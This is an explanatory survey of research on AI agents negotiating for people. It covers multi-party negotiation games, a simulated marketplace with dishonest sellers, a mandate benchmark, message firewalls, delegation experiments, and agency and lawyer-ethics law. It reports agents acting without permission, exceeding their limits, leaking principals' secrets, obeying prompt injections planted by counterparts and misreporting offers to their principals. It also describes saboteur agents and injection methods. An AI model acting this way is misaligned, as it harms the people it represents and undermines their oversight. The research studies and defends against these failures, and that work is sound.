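When several parties have to agree, one hostile agent can spoil the outcome for all of them. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, adapted a classroom exercise in which a company, Eventix, wants to build a coastal sports zone in Aberdeen. It negotiates with the Ministry of Culture and Sport, the city's governor, a workers' union, the neighbouring cities and an environmental group called the Green Alliance. The six parties must agree on the government grant, the location of the buildings, environmental protection, compensation for the neighbouring cities and the share of jobs reserved for union members.

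The options combine into 720 possible deals. Each party has a secret score for every deal, up to 100, and a minimum score below which it should refuse. A deal passes if it meets the minimums of at least five parties, including Eventix and the ministry, so either of those two can veto it.

The table gives four parties' scores for two deals. Both deals include a £1.5 billion grant, measures to improve the environment, £200 million in compensation, and equal numbers of union and non-union workers. One deal lets Eventix put a few buildings offshore, while the other requires it to build on land.

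| Party | Minimum | Some offshore building | Onshore only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eventix (veto) | 55 | 57 | 49 |
| Ministry (veto) | 65 | 81 | 75 |
| Neighbouring cities | 31 | 48 | 54 |
| Green Alliance | 50 | 77 | 100 |

All four can accept the deal with some offshore building, so it passes if either the governor or the union also agrees. If the Green Alliance insists on an onshore site, it raises its own score to the maximum of 100 but pushes Eventix below its minimum, and the deal fails even if the other five parties want it. In one game with a greedy agent, Eventix itself eventually proposed the onshore version. It had worked out that 49 points were too few, but hoped for the ten-point bonus it would receive if everyone agreed.

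When all six GPT-4 agents were willing to compromise, 81% of games ended in a valid deal. That fell to 57% when the Green Alliance was greedy and to 27% when Eventix was. The researchers also tested a saboteur, which preferred no deal and was told to isolate another party. Games with a saboteur succeeded 63% of the time when it chose its own victim and 58% when the researchers chose for it. Each figure is based on about 20 games, so only the drop to 27% is clearly too large to be chance.

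The other agents often noticed that the saboteur's proposals were far from what most parties wanted, and went along with the majority instead. The saboteur did better when it shared some preferences with Eventix and the ministry, the two parties that had a veto. It could then side with them, and its victim got a lower score in the final deal.

### A market with dishonest restaurants

These early games had few players and no choice of trading partner. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Microsoft, simulated markets of restaurants and building contractors, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. An AI agent represented each customer and each business. The customers' agents searched a directory, messaged businesses, received priced proposals and paid for the one they chose.

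Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, and an order missing even one of these was worth nothing. For example, a customer might want a plate of flautas, which costs $11 on average, from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The researchers valued a complete order at twice the average price, so this one would be worth $22. If the agent pays $10 for it, the customer gains $12, but if the restaurant has no live music, the customer loses the $10. When the researchers gave agents the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

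The researchers then wrote dishonest descriptions for some businesses. Some claimed false awards and certificates. Others invented reviews and customer numbers, or warned that competitors were unsafe. Two used prompt injection. The milder one posed as a system instruction to choose that business, and the stronger one posed as an emergency warning against its rivals.

| Customer's model | False awards, fake reviews, scare stories | Injected instructions |
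|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | virtually no effect | virtually no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | little effect | little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | little effect | the stronger version shifted about half the payments among restaurants |
| GPT-4o | more payments to the dishonest business | often all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | more payments, especially after false awards and fake reviews | often all payments |

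A low rate of successful manipulation can also mean that the targeted agent is incompetent. Qwen3-14B, for example, rarely managed to pay anyone, including dishonest businesses.

Every model favored the first proposal it received, so a business could gain an advantage without lying by replying first. When several proposals arrived, agents chose the first 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, although it was only 4.5 times for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted every dishonest description, chose the first proposal every time in some conditions.

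Accepting the first offer harms the customer only if a later one would have been cheaper or a better match. When the search returned 100 restaurants instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to reason very little) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable restaurants and then accepted early offers from them. When agents accept early offers, a business may gain more by replying faster than by lowering its price. A simple remedy would be to block payment until a set number of proposals has arrived or a deadline has passed.

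### Tests on models from 2025 and 2026

Newer models have since replaced the ones in the Microsoft experiment. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each agent represented a person in matters such as a refund dispute, a medical bill or the sale of a bicycle. It knew the person's limit and some private facts, and had to ask the person before accepting offers close to that limit.

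The counterpart followed a script that fixed how fast it conceded. Liu ran every situation in several versions. Four of them differed from the version with a cooperative counterpart only in the wording of the counterpart's messages, so any average difference in results came from the wording. Injected instructions raised the share of negotiations in which the agent broke its limit, acted without approval or revealed a secret by 16 percentage points. Giving an excuse for requesting private information raised it by 4 points. False deadlines and invented legal or policy limits made no detectable difference.

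That last result counts only breaches, so the agents may still have believed the false claims. Suppose a customer will accept a refund of $120 or more, and the company would pay $200 but falsely says that its rules cap refunds at $140. If the customer's agent believes this and settles for $140, it loses the customer $60 without breaking its limit or revealing a secret, so the loss is not counted as a breach.

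Agents followed injected instructions in 5% to 57% of the negotiations that contained one, depending on the model. The model with the best overall record, a version of Google's Gemma 4, followed them in 25%. Liu ran the models with their reasoning switched off or turned down and did not test the leading commercial ones. The results therefore show that prompt injection is still a serious problem for cheap agents that people or small firms might run themselves, but they are weaker evidence about the best agents available.

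### What to look for in a transcript

A signed deal is poor evidence that an agent resisted pressure. Of the agreements that the 17 models reached, 48% involved at least one breach of the principal's limit, authority or confidence. A principal or auditor needs the full messages and the agent's mandate to find such breaches, because they can't recognize a leaked limit without knowing what it was.

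**Deference to claims the agent cannot check.** An agent can't inspect a restaurant's kitchen or telephone a rival buyer, so it has to decide how far to trust what the counterpart says. In some of Liu's negotiations, a company or landlord falsely claimed that its offer was final and that there was nobody to appeal to. Agents appealed in only 56% of these cases, although an appeal was always possible. The sign to look for is an agent conceding after an unsupported claim without asking for evidence or trying to check it. One such concession proves little, because some final offers really are final, but an agent that gives way to most unsupported claims has a problem.

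An agent may be too eager to agree if it accepts the first offer while still waiting for replies from other sellers, though this can be sensible when time is short or the offer is unusually good. Another sign is a counteroffer that is worse for the principal than the counterpart's last proposal, as when the GPT-4 buyers answered an asking price with a higher one. Such counteroffers can't be justified on price. A program can find them by comparing consecutive offers.

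**Disclosure of the reservation price.** Depending on the model, agents told the counterpart their principal's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. Sixteen of the 17 models revealed the limit more often than they broke it. Liu detected disclosures with a program that flags any sentence containing the limit and words such as "lowest" or "accept", unless the agent is only repeating the counterpart's offer. The program misses paraphrases and limits that a counterpart could infer from the agent's pattern of concessions. A final price exactly at the limit is also a reason to examine the negotiation more closely.

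Liu also measured how much an agent loses by stating its limit. A simple rule-based agent kept 0.70 of the surplus available to it when it did not state its limit, and nothing when it did, because the scripted counterpart then offered exactly that amount and refused to change its offer. Two language models lost about 0.3 of the available surplus when one such sentence was added, in negotiations that ended in a deal both with and without it. These are worst-case figures, since AI counterparts often fail to exploit a limit they have learned, as with the ping-pong balls in Project Deal.

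An agent that mistakes a command in a message for an instruction from its principal usually does something the principal never asked for right after reading it. It may send a passport number to a refund desk or accept an offer that needed approval. It may also justify the action by citing a rule that isn't in its instructions. If the agent reveals its limit, as with the injection entry at MIT, the leak alone doesn't show whether it obeyed a false command or just answered a question. An auditor has to read the message before the leak, and can replay the negotiation several times without the suspicious text to see whether the agent still reveals its limit.

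### Filters and what they cost

Better instructions are the easiest defence to add, but they did little for Qwen3.5-9B, the only model on which Liu tried them. A checklist of the agent's duties made no detectable difference. Protective instructions from another benchmark reduced breaches, but they also cut the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 59% to 26%, and the agent handled fewer negotiations correctly overall. A program designed to block unauthorised acceptances stopped nearly all of them, but it could not prevent disclosures because it did not read messages.

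Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, put one filter between the counterpart and the agent and another between the agent and its principal's personal data. Suppose a desk seller writes that the price is $75, delivery is on Friday, another buyer is on the way and the offer ends in ten minutes. In the first filter, a language model turns this message into a form with fixed fields, such as price and delivery date. An ordinary program then checks every entry and deletes anything the form does not allow. If the form has no field for other buyers or deadlines, the agent receives only "$75" and "Friday".

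The counterpart may fool the language model that fills in the form, but persuasive wording cannot influence the checking program, because it does not interpret language. A hotel could put an instruction in its own name, so the program replaces each name with a label such as "hotel_3" and restores the original only in messages to the counterpart.

The other filter makes personal data less precise before the agent receives it. A home address becomes "the Paris area" and an exact age becomes "adult". The filter never receives the counterpart's messages, so the counterpart can't manipulate it into releasing more. Making data less precise protected it much better than passing or blocking each item. In a comparison using GPT-5, attackers obtained private data in 67.3% of attempts against a pass-or-block filter and 5.5% against the two firewalls.

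The researchers tested the firewalls on 864 attacks in which a travel, property or insurance agent tried to extract private data or steer the customer's agent into unwanted actions. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded in the travel tests.

| Model | Data attacks, no firewalls | Data attacks, firewalls | Steering attacks, no firewalls | Steering attacks, firewalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
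| GPT-5 | 88.5% | 7.8% | 55.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | 9.2% | 32.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8% | 7.3% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 8.1% | 19.0% | 1.2% |

For GPT-5, the form alone cut successful steering to 1.1%, which is not clearly different from the result with both filters. Protecting private data required both filters, since data attacks succeeded 20.7% of the time with the form alone and 29.3% with the data filter alone.

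The agents performed about as well with the firewalls as without them. In the tests with data attacks, the ratings of GPT-5's travel plans rose slightly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 96% of the required parts of its task, up from 83%, perhaps because it had fewer distractions. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 90.5% to 86.7%, which may be chance. Each filter needs one extra call to a language model per turn, and the length of that call does not grow with the conversation. For each kind of task, someone also has to supply examples that a model can use to write the rules. The rules worked nearly as well for customers whose data was not used to write them. Against GPT-5, 9.1% of data attacks on those customers succeeded, compared with 6.4% for the others.

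The filters cannot check whether an entry on the form is true or whether the principal would want what it offers. About three quarters of the steering attacks that still worked persuaded the agent to choose an unsuitable option, mostly insurance products and extras that the customer did not need. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that a false price or rating passes the check if it has the right format. The agent may even trust it more once the filter has removed the pushy language around it. Protection against such lies has to come from outside the conversation, for example from a booking confirmation or a trusted price database.

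Haggling makes the choice of fields harder. A field for rival offers lets a seller enter an invented one, but without that field an honest seller can't mention a real one. Without a field for delivery speed, the desk buyer and seller couldn't have discovered the gain from the faster van. The data filter causes a similar problem with the reservation price. An agent told only that its principal will pay "between $50 and $100" can't determine whether to accept $85. A separate program could hold the exact limit and approve or refuse each deal, so that the language model never has the number and can't reveal it.

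### Whether better models would solve the problem

In the simulated restaurants, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored most of the tricks that worked on GPT-4o and small open models. This seems to give only limited support for waiting for better models, because the dishonest businesses used fixed descriptions written in advance. An agent that ignores a fake award may still give way to a capable counterpart that can read its replies, identify its priorities and try something else.

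In the firewall tests, the attackers did adapt over several messages, and without protection GPT-5 did worst of the four models on both kinds of attack. The same model played both sides in every test, so this result may reflect GPT-5's strength as an attacker rather than its weakness as a defender. GPT-5 was probably a better persuader than Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to test every model as a defender against every other model as an attacker.

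Attackers seem to need some skill. In the Aberdeen game, GPT-4 could act as a saboteur, but GPT-3.5, given the same instructions, failed to make proposals that served its own interests and hurt the others. An upgrade that helps agents resist manipulation may therefore also help their counterparts manipulate them. If both abilities improve at the same rate, principals may be no safer, much as the price advantages of Opus nearly cancelled out in Project Deal when both sides had it. A principal who keeps an old agent while counterparts upgrade would be worse off.

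Larger models do not reliably resist even simple attacks either. In the Qwen3.5 family, the smallest model obeyed injected instructions in 15% of Liu's negotiations, the mid-sized 9B model in 57% and the larger 27B model in 35%. The smallest may have done well only because it was too weak to understand the instruction, as it also broke its principal's limit in 26% of all negotiations. A model that resists one attack may also be vulnerable to another. Without the firewalls, attackers could steer Claude Sonnet 4 only 4.4% of the time in the travel tests, but it gave them private data in more than half of their attempts. A firm choosing an agent should therefore test it separately for each weakness, against the most capable counterpart it can find, and repeat the tests when the other side can use better models.

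## Adviser, coach or delegate: how much authority people hand over

However well an agent does in tests, its principal still has to decide how much it may do without asking. In Project Deal, Anthropic settled this for everyone by letting the agents handle everything. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, instead gave 243 people the choice on every turn of a bargaining game, and compared three ways of offering them an AI's help. (This is a different team from the one behind the shop simulation.)

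### A trading game with optional help

Three strangers trade coloured chips that are worth real money. Each starts with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. For the other colours, the computer gives each player a private value between 10 cents and $1 per chip. If one player values blue chips at 20 cents and another at 90 cents, every blue chip that moves from the first to the second creates 70 cents of surplus. The number of green chips given in return determines how the two players split that surplus.

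On each turn, one player offers chips of one colour for chips of another, such as seven red for three green. The other two privately accept or decline, and if both accept, the computer picks one of them at random. The game ends after nine turns, and players keep what they have gained. Players cannot chat, so they cannot plead, threaten or invent a rival buyer.

Each person played one game with each kind of help, in random order. The adviser recommended a move, which the player could send or change. The coach commented on a move the player had already drafted. The delegate made the move itself, and the player could read its reasons but not stop the move. All three ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

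| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who would choose it for another game | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Offers made with its help | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Group's share of the best possible surplus | 54% | 56% | 62% |
| Surplus per completed trade | $2.94 | $2.82 | $3.20 |

The best possible surplus is what a planner who knew everyone's values could achieve without leaving anyone worse off. The remaining 21% of players wanted no AI.

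Players liked the adviser most but gained most with the delegate. Multiplying the surplus per trade by the number of trades gives about $3.92 per player in the adviser games and $4.64 in the delegate games, a difference of about 70 cents.

The evidence that delegates help at all is weaker than those figures suggest. In an earlier study without AI, groups reached 53.7% of the best possible surplus, 8.4 points less than the delegate groups. That difference is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.033) but not after correcting for three such comparisons (p = 0.10). Zhu and colleagues call their AI superhuman because groups made up entirely of AI players reached 59.5% in simulations, but that is only a modest lead over the groups without AI.

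Choosing the adviser was also reasonable, because the instructions deliberately left out how well the AI played, and a player who handed a turn to the delegate could not take it back. One person who chose the adviser wrote, "I also like that I still have full control." During play, people used the delegate more than the survey suggests, letting it make almost half their offers. They let an AI answer offers for them only about a quarter of the time.

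### Why people who didn't delegate also gained

In the delegate games, players who never used the AI to make an offer gained 21.8% of the group's best possible surplus, compared with 20.1% for those who did and 17.9% for players in the earlier study.

The claim that half the benefit went to non-users comes from the averages, which imply that about 65% of players used the delegate and 35% did not. The users' extra 2.2 points, multiplied by 65%, add 1.4 points to the overall average. The non-users' extra 3.9 points, multiplied by 35%, add about the same.

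A non-user can gain from someone else's delegate because the trades it proposes can also benefit the person who accepts them. People tended to propose small, even swaps. When two players would both gain from exchanging ten chips and one offers only three, both lose most of the surplus. The delegate proposed bigger and less even trades, which left more for the player who accepted them and, on average, slightly less for the player it represented. In Project Deal, a better agent gained on price at the counterpart's expense. Here, both sides could gain because people had been failing to create much of the available surplus.

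Zhu and colleagues think the adviser and coach achieved less because players did not always follow their advice. Players changed 29% of the adviser's recommended offers, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only 31% changed their own offer after hearing from the coach, and when responding to offers they kept their first decision 96% of the time.

The trade figures fit this account poorly. Completed trades that people proposed by hand created $3.11 in the delegate games and $2.68 in the adviser games, a gap of 43 cents. The gap over all trades was 26 cents, so it was probably even smaller for the AI's own offers. Much of the delegate games' advantage therefore came from offers people wrote themselves. People may have copied the bolder offers they saw delegates make, or the weaker bargainers may have handed over their turns, leaving the better ones to make offers by hand.

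The second possibility also casts doubt on the claim about non-users. Players chose whether to delegate, so the non-users may simply have been good at the game. The revised paper includes this in its explanation and gives a good reason. In the adviser games, players completed 158 trades that the AI had suggested, yet non-users did slightly worse than players without any AI. If good AI offers were enough to help non-users, they should have helped there too. The non-users' gain in the delegate games could also be chance (p = 0.054, or 0.16 after correction). "About half" is best read as the most that non-users might have received from other people's delegates.

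Two features of the experiment may have favoured the delegate. The AI took more than ten seconds of each 60-second turn, and players using the adviser or coach had to read its advice and act on it in the time left. The other players also did not know that an AI might be making the offers, and might have been more suspicious of a large, uneven trade if they had.

### People, language models and a calculating program

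The figures for people without AI come from *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), in which 216 people played the same game with two, three or four colours. The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models and to groups made up of copies of a program written for the game. The language models were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, so their results are for an older generation of models.

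The program was Bayesian, meaning it kept a probability for every set of values the other players might have and revised those probabilities as it learned more. Before each offer, it calculated its gain from every possible trade, multiplied each gain by the chance that someone would accept, and chose the trade with the highest result. If both players declined, it ruled out the values at which they should have accepted.

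The program's groups reached 74% to 80% of the best possible surplus. With three colours, GPT-4o's groups reached 62% and people 59%. Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed at 42% to 45% regardless of the number of colours. Longer prompts that made the models first compare several offers did not substantially improve the results.

GPT-4o and the human players got similar totals but traded very differently. People mostly offered one chip for one chip, and other players often declined. The language models offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and often proposed trades that would lose them money. Other copies of the same model usually accepted. The program asked for more chips than it offered, and the other players often declined.

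Eagerly accepting trades could also leave players unable to take better ones later. In one game, a player valued blue chips at 30 cents and red ones at 10 cents. On the first turn she gave nine red for nine blue and gained $1.80. On the second turn another player offered ten blue for ten red, which would have gained her $2.00, but she had only one red chip left. This often happened to GPT-4o's players.

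Everyone in this study played only against opponents of the same kind. GPT-4o was generous to other copies of GPT-4o, which were equally generous in return, so the group lost little. A principal would lose a great deal if their agent gave five chips for one to a counterpart that never did the same. The program also benefited from playing its own copies, because it assumed that others would accept any offer that left them better off, which isn't true of people who refuse uneven swaps on principle.

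The study also casts doubt on the no-AI baseline in *Choose Your Agent*, which the paper gives as 53.7%, the average for all 216 people. Qian and colleagues report 59% for people with three colours and at least 54% in every version, so the overall average should be higher. The two papers also disagree on whether those people received a base payment of $4 or $10. If the correct baseline were 59%, the delegate's lead over it would shrink from 8.4 points to about 3. The gap between the delegate and the adviser would remain, since the same people played both games.

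### What a mandate has to settle

In the chip game, the computer set the values, and those numbers were the only thing to keep secret. An agent that haggles over a refund or a desk needs a fuller mandate. Liu's tests with 17 open-weight models, which showed how well hostile messages work, also used such a mandate. The benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, combines each of 252 situations with seven kinds of counterpart behaviour, making 1,764 scenarios.

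Its mandates have two limits, while most instructions have one. For the desk, they might let the agent accept any price up to $70, require it to ask before accepting a price above $70 and up to $80, and forbid it to pay more. The first limit saves the buyer from having to approve obvious bargains, and the second protects her if she cannot be reached.

The mandate also has to specify what the agent may disclose. Banning all disclosure would be a poor rule, because in Liu's scenarios a company raises its offer when the agent produces a receipt. But the agent's notes also contain about five sensitive facts, such as a diagnosis or an account balance. In 28% of the situations some documents need the principal's approval, and in 47% the mandate forbids sharing one particular fact that the agent might otherwise mention.

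Principals also change their minds. In 30% of the situations, the principal tightens the limit on the third turn. After such a change, 13% of the agents' agreements met the old limit but broke the new one.

An agent succeeded if it reached a deal within its mandate, or walked away when no such deal existed. In either case, it had to do so without breaking a limit, acting without permission or revealing a secret. The table shows five of the 17 models.

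| Model | Succeeded | Reached a deal | Acted without permission | Revealed the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 75% | 82% | 10% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 50% | 74% | 4% | 33% |
| Granite 4.2 30B | 40% | 70% | 2% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38% | 53% | 13% | 18% |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 6% | 44% | 20% | 80% |

Granite almost always asked when it had to, but it revealed its principal's limit to the counterpart in nearly half of its negotiations. Obeying a mandate and keeping it secret are evidently separate skills. Even the best model sometimes revealed a limit. In one dispute, an internet provider had offered a credit of $140, and the Gemma agent threatened a formal complaint unless its client got at least $145, which was her true limit. The company paid exactly that. Using a limit as a threat is natural, and hard to prevent with a general instruction to be discreet.

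Liu's counterparts never ask whether the agent has any authority, but a real seller may want to know before turning other buyers away. The buyer could give the agent a signed mandate, an idea Anthropic has proposed. This would show the seller that she really sent the agent, but if the mandate includes her $80 limit, it would also reveal the most she will pay. A better mandate would prove only that the agent may buy a desk for her, and leave out the limit. She would then keep her bargaining position, but if the agent overspent, she would find it harder to argue that the seller should have known about the limit.

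### How far to trust the benchmark

No independent team has reproduced these results. Liu, the paper's only author, promises to release the code and transcripts but did not publish them with the paper. The design makes the scores easier to check than most, because fixed rules determine both the counterpart's offers and the agent's score, so the results don't depend on how another model negotiates or grades. A simple program that could see only what the agents saw succeeded 92% of the time, so the tasks were possible.

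That 92% is inflated, because Liu wrote the program knowing how the scenarios name their sensitive documents. Liu also relaxed some definitions of a breach after looking at early results, which raised success by at most 5.9 points for any model and left the ranking almost unchanged. Nobody checked the leak-detection program's results by hand. Each model faced each scenario only once, and the best two, at 75% and 71%, are too close to rank with confidence.

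The large gaps between models are therefore more reliable than the percentages themselves. A model that scores 6% is very probably a worse representative than one that scores 75%. But the better model might not serve a real person properly three times out of four, because the people, companies and messages were all artificial.

### When the agent should ask

In the benchmark, asking the principal a question uses only one of the agent's ten turns, and the simulated principal replies at once and is always sure what she wants. A real principal may be asleep, and another customer may buy the desk before she answers. In Liang and Xu's supply contracts, delay could reduce a deal's value by a fifth or more when time mattered.

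Whether an agent should check with its principal before agreeing to a deal depends on how likely she is to refuse, how much a wrong deal would cost her and how much the interruption would cost her. Suppose she has a one in ten chance of refusing, and she values the five minutes it takes to answer at $3. If a wrong deal would cost her $20, asking saves her $2 on average, which is less than the interruption costs. If a wrong deal would cost her $2,000, as it might with a supply contract, asking saves her $200 on average and is worth the interruption.

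The same reasoning favours asking for approval only when an offer falls in a band near the limit, rather than for every offer. At two minutes per approval, approving 10,000 deals takes a firm about 333 hours. If only one deal in ten falls in the band, it takes about 33. The firm still has to choose the band carefully, because poor deals will go through without review if it is too narrow, and staff will still have to approve most deals if it is too wide.

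Asking the principal for a decision helps only if the agent reports the negotiation accurately. In Liu's tests, one model's agents asked their principals to approve an amount the counterpart hadn't offered in 27% of negotiations. For every other model, the figure was 7% or less. Some of these were harmless requests to approve a counteroffer, but in others the principal was deciding about an offer that did not exist. Principals should see the counterpart's actual offer next to the agent's summary.

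Pausing can also reveal roughly where the buyer's limit is. If an agent replies instantly at $65 but takes an hour at $72, the seller can guess that $72 is inside the band and that the limit isn't far above it. The agent could hide this by delaying some of its other replies too, but that would slow the negotiation.

Zhu and colleagues suggest a veto window as a compromise. The agent shows the principal a proposed deal, which goes ahead unless she objects within a set time. This takes less attention than approving each deal, but a principal who feels obliged to inspect every deal loses that benefit, and one who misses the message lets a deal through without reading it. If the seller is already committed while the window is open, the buyer can also use the time to look for a better price elsewhere. A fair-minded seller might accept a ten-minute window but not a day-long one, unless the seller's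 side has the same right.

In the chip game, people used the AI about twice as often to make offers as to answer them. This suggests another way to divide the work, in which the agent conducts the whole negotiation and the principal only accepts or rejects the final deal. That is probably enough delegation for a desk, but a principal with 10,000 supply contracts would still have too many decisions to make.

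### Who pays the extra $10

Suppose the desk buyer's agent agrees to pay $90, despite its $80 limit. If the deal binds her, she loses $10, because she could have bought the same desk elsewhere for $80.

A buyer is generally not bound by a deal that her human agent had no authority to make, unless she gave the seller reason to think he had it. If she is not bound, the seller may have a claim against the agent. An AI agent has no money and cannot be sued, so the buyer, the seller or the company that supplied the agent has to bear the loss.

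American law recognised software that makes contracts long before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, calls such software an "electronic agent". Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did. Section 10 lets people undo some of their own mistakes when dealing with another party's program, such as ordering 11 desks instead of one, if the program gave them no chance to correct the error. It doesn't help a buyer whose own program made the mistake. She would have to rely on the general law of mistake, which seldom helps if the other side neither caused the error nor had reason to notice it.

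The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) starts from a similar position in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024. A model law is a template and binds nobody until a country enacts it. The accompanying guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own. Article 7 attributes an agent's action to whoever uses the system for that purpose, even if the result is unexpected, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. The $90 offer therefore counts as the buyer's. Other law determines the consequences, including whether she can cancel for mistake.

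Under Article 8, which countries may leave out, the seller may not rely on the $90 deal if the buyer could not reasonably have expected her agent to make it and the seller knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it.

Both conditions are hard to meet in an ordinary sale. If the desk was advertised at $95, an offer of $90 gives the seller no reason to suspect that the agent is exceeding its limit. Even if the agent had said earlier that $80 was its final price, that might not help, since buyers say that all the time and then pay more. A signed mandate with an $80 ceiling would be much better evidence, but it protects the buyer only if the seller knows about it, and by showing it she would have lost the chance of a lower price.

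The first condition may become harder to meet as research accumulates. In the shop simulation, some buyer agents went over budget in more than a tenth of their negotiations. A seller could argue that anyone who uses such an agent should expect it to overspend sometimes. No one knows yet whether courts would accept this argument.

Her case is far stronger if the seller planted an instruction that made the agent pay $90. According to UNCITRAL's guide, Article 8 can cover errors caused by outside interference, and a seller who wrote the instruction can hardly claim he didn't know. She would still need the messages to prove it, which is a good reason to keep them.

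The European Law Institute, a body that drafts proposals for European law, pays more attention to the buyer's control over the agent. Its rules, adopted in April 2025, apply to consumers who use what it calls digital assistants (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). They treat the consumer's contract with the assistant's supplier separately from her contract with the seller (*ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II*). Article 6 requires the supplier to let her confirm or object to deals, or opt out altogether. Article 22 limits when the assistant's actions count as hers.

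If the desk came from a furniture shop, the buyer might therefore be able to stop the $90 deal before it went through. If the supplier never gave her the chance, she would have a complaint against the supplier as well. The rules would not cover her if she were buying from another private person or acting for a firm. They are proposals, so she could rely on them only where a legislature or a contract had adopted them. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of contract terms for firms, but the institute had not yet approved the May 2026 version.

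The marketplace's terms may matter more than any of these texts. The UN model law lets the parties agree on how to attribute an agent's actions, and UNCITRAL says this includes a platform's rules if both sides have accepted them. The parties can also agree to set Article 8 aside. A marketplace could make every deal final as soon as two agents agree, or give both principals an hour to object. The model law also leaves open any claim the buyer has against the agent's supplier. Few people would sue over $10, so for small purchases her best protection is a payment limit of $80 that the agent cannot change.

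## Lawyers' rules and the case for negotiating without manipulation

A payment limit stops an agent from overspending, but not from lying to get a lower price. In October 2026, the Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* reported that Anthropic was looking for rules on how its agents should treat the other side. According to NDTV Profit's summary of the article, two people familiar with Anthropic's thinking said the company was asking law firms how lawyers represent a client while still respecting a fair outcome. Anthropic declined to comment.

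Anthropic is reportedly considering how often an agent should consult its principal during a negotiation, and whether the principal should digitally sign a document setting out the agent's instructions and rules. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish news article, likens this document to a power of attorney. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* compares it to the mandate in the French Civil Code, which since 1804 has barred human agents from exceeding the powers their principals gave them. A signature can't show that the agent follows its rules or tells the truth about rival offers.

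An agent therefore still has to decide how far to trust the agents it meets. Anthropic wants its agents to be wary without becoming "paranoid", according to one of the newspaper's sources, and an agent can lose money either by believing a liar or by doubting an honest seller. Suppose the desk buyer's agent offers $65, and the seller's agent replies that another customer has offered $70. Raising the bid to $71 secures the desk and leaves the buyer, whose limit is $80, with a gain of $9. Staying at $65 gains her $15 if the other customer is invented and nothing if he is real, so it is the better choice only if the claim is less than 40% likely to be true. If sellers' agents rarely lied, buyers' agents could believe such claims without this calculation.

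### What a lawyer may say

Lawyers are a natural model for AI negotiators because they owe loyalty to one side and some honesty to the other. A lawyer must keep the client's secrets, pursue the client's interests diligently and accept the client's decision on whether to settle. Other human agents have similar duties. According to Realtid, Anthropic's report on Project Swap mentions American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price for a client.

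Lawyers' duty of honesty to the other side comes from Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association (ABA) Model Rules, a template from which each state adopts its own version. Under Washington Courts' *RPC 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* (1985), a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact, meaning one that matters to the other side's decision. A lawyer must also disclose a material fact when silence would assist a client's crime or fraud, unless the confidentiality rule forbids it. Otherwise, a lawyer generally has no duty to inform the other side. A lawyer selling the desk may not say it is oak when it is pine, but doesn't have to mention that a nearby shop has just cut its price.

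The official comment on the rule makes an exception for estimates of value and statements about what a party would accept, because by convention negotiators don't ordinarily treat these as statements of material fact. PLI's *Misrepresenting the Client’s “Bottom Line”*, an article from a legal-training organisation, applies the exception to false claims about a client's limit. A lawyer with authority to pay $80 may therefore say that the client won't go above $60, which lawyers call puffing.

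The ABA's ethics committee confirmed the exception in an April 2006 opinion on lawyers' truthfulness in negotiation, summarised in Resolution Systems Institute's *Formal Opinion 06-439*. The committee was mainly concerned with mediators who carry messages between two sides in separate rooms. According to ABA Journal's *Rules of the Game*, it held lawyers to the same standard of truthfulness there as in other negotiations. Using an intermediary doesn't excuse a lie, and the same should apply when the intermediary is an AI agent.

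*Must lawyers always tell the truth even when negotiating settlement agreements* (The Law for Lawyers Today, 2024) repeats the committee's example of a lie that lawyers may not tell. In pay talks, an employer's lawyer overstates the cost of a benefit he knows will cost only $20 per employee. The law firm McGuireWoods notes that state bars have punished lawyers for lying about insurance policy limits and for settling a case without revealing that the client had died.

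A 2015 opinion from California, which had no equivalent of Rule 4.1 at the time, sorted five statements the same way. According to the legal website Ezel, a lawyer may not invent an eyewitness, inflate a client's wages, misstate an insurance limit, or threaten bankruptcy when the client knows he is ineligible. Overstating the client's bottom line is allowed, because the other side shouldn't expect to rely on it. The distinction has little to do with the size of the lie, since a false bottom line can easily move the price further than an inflated wage.

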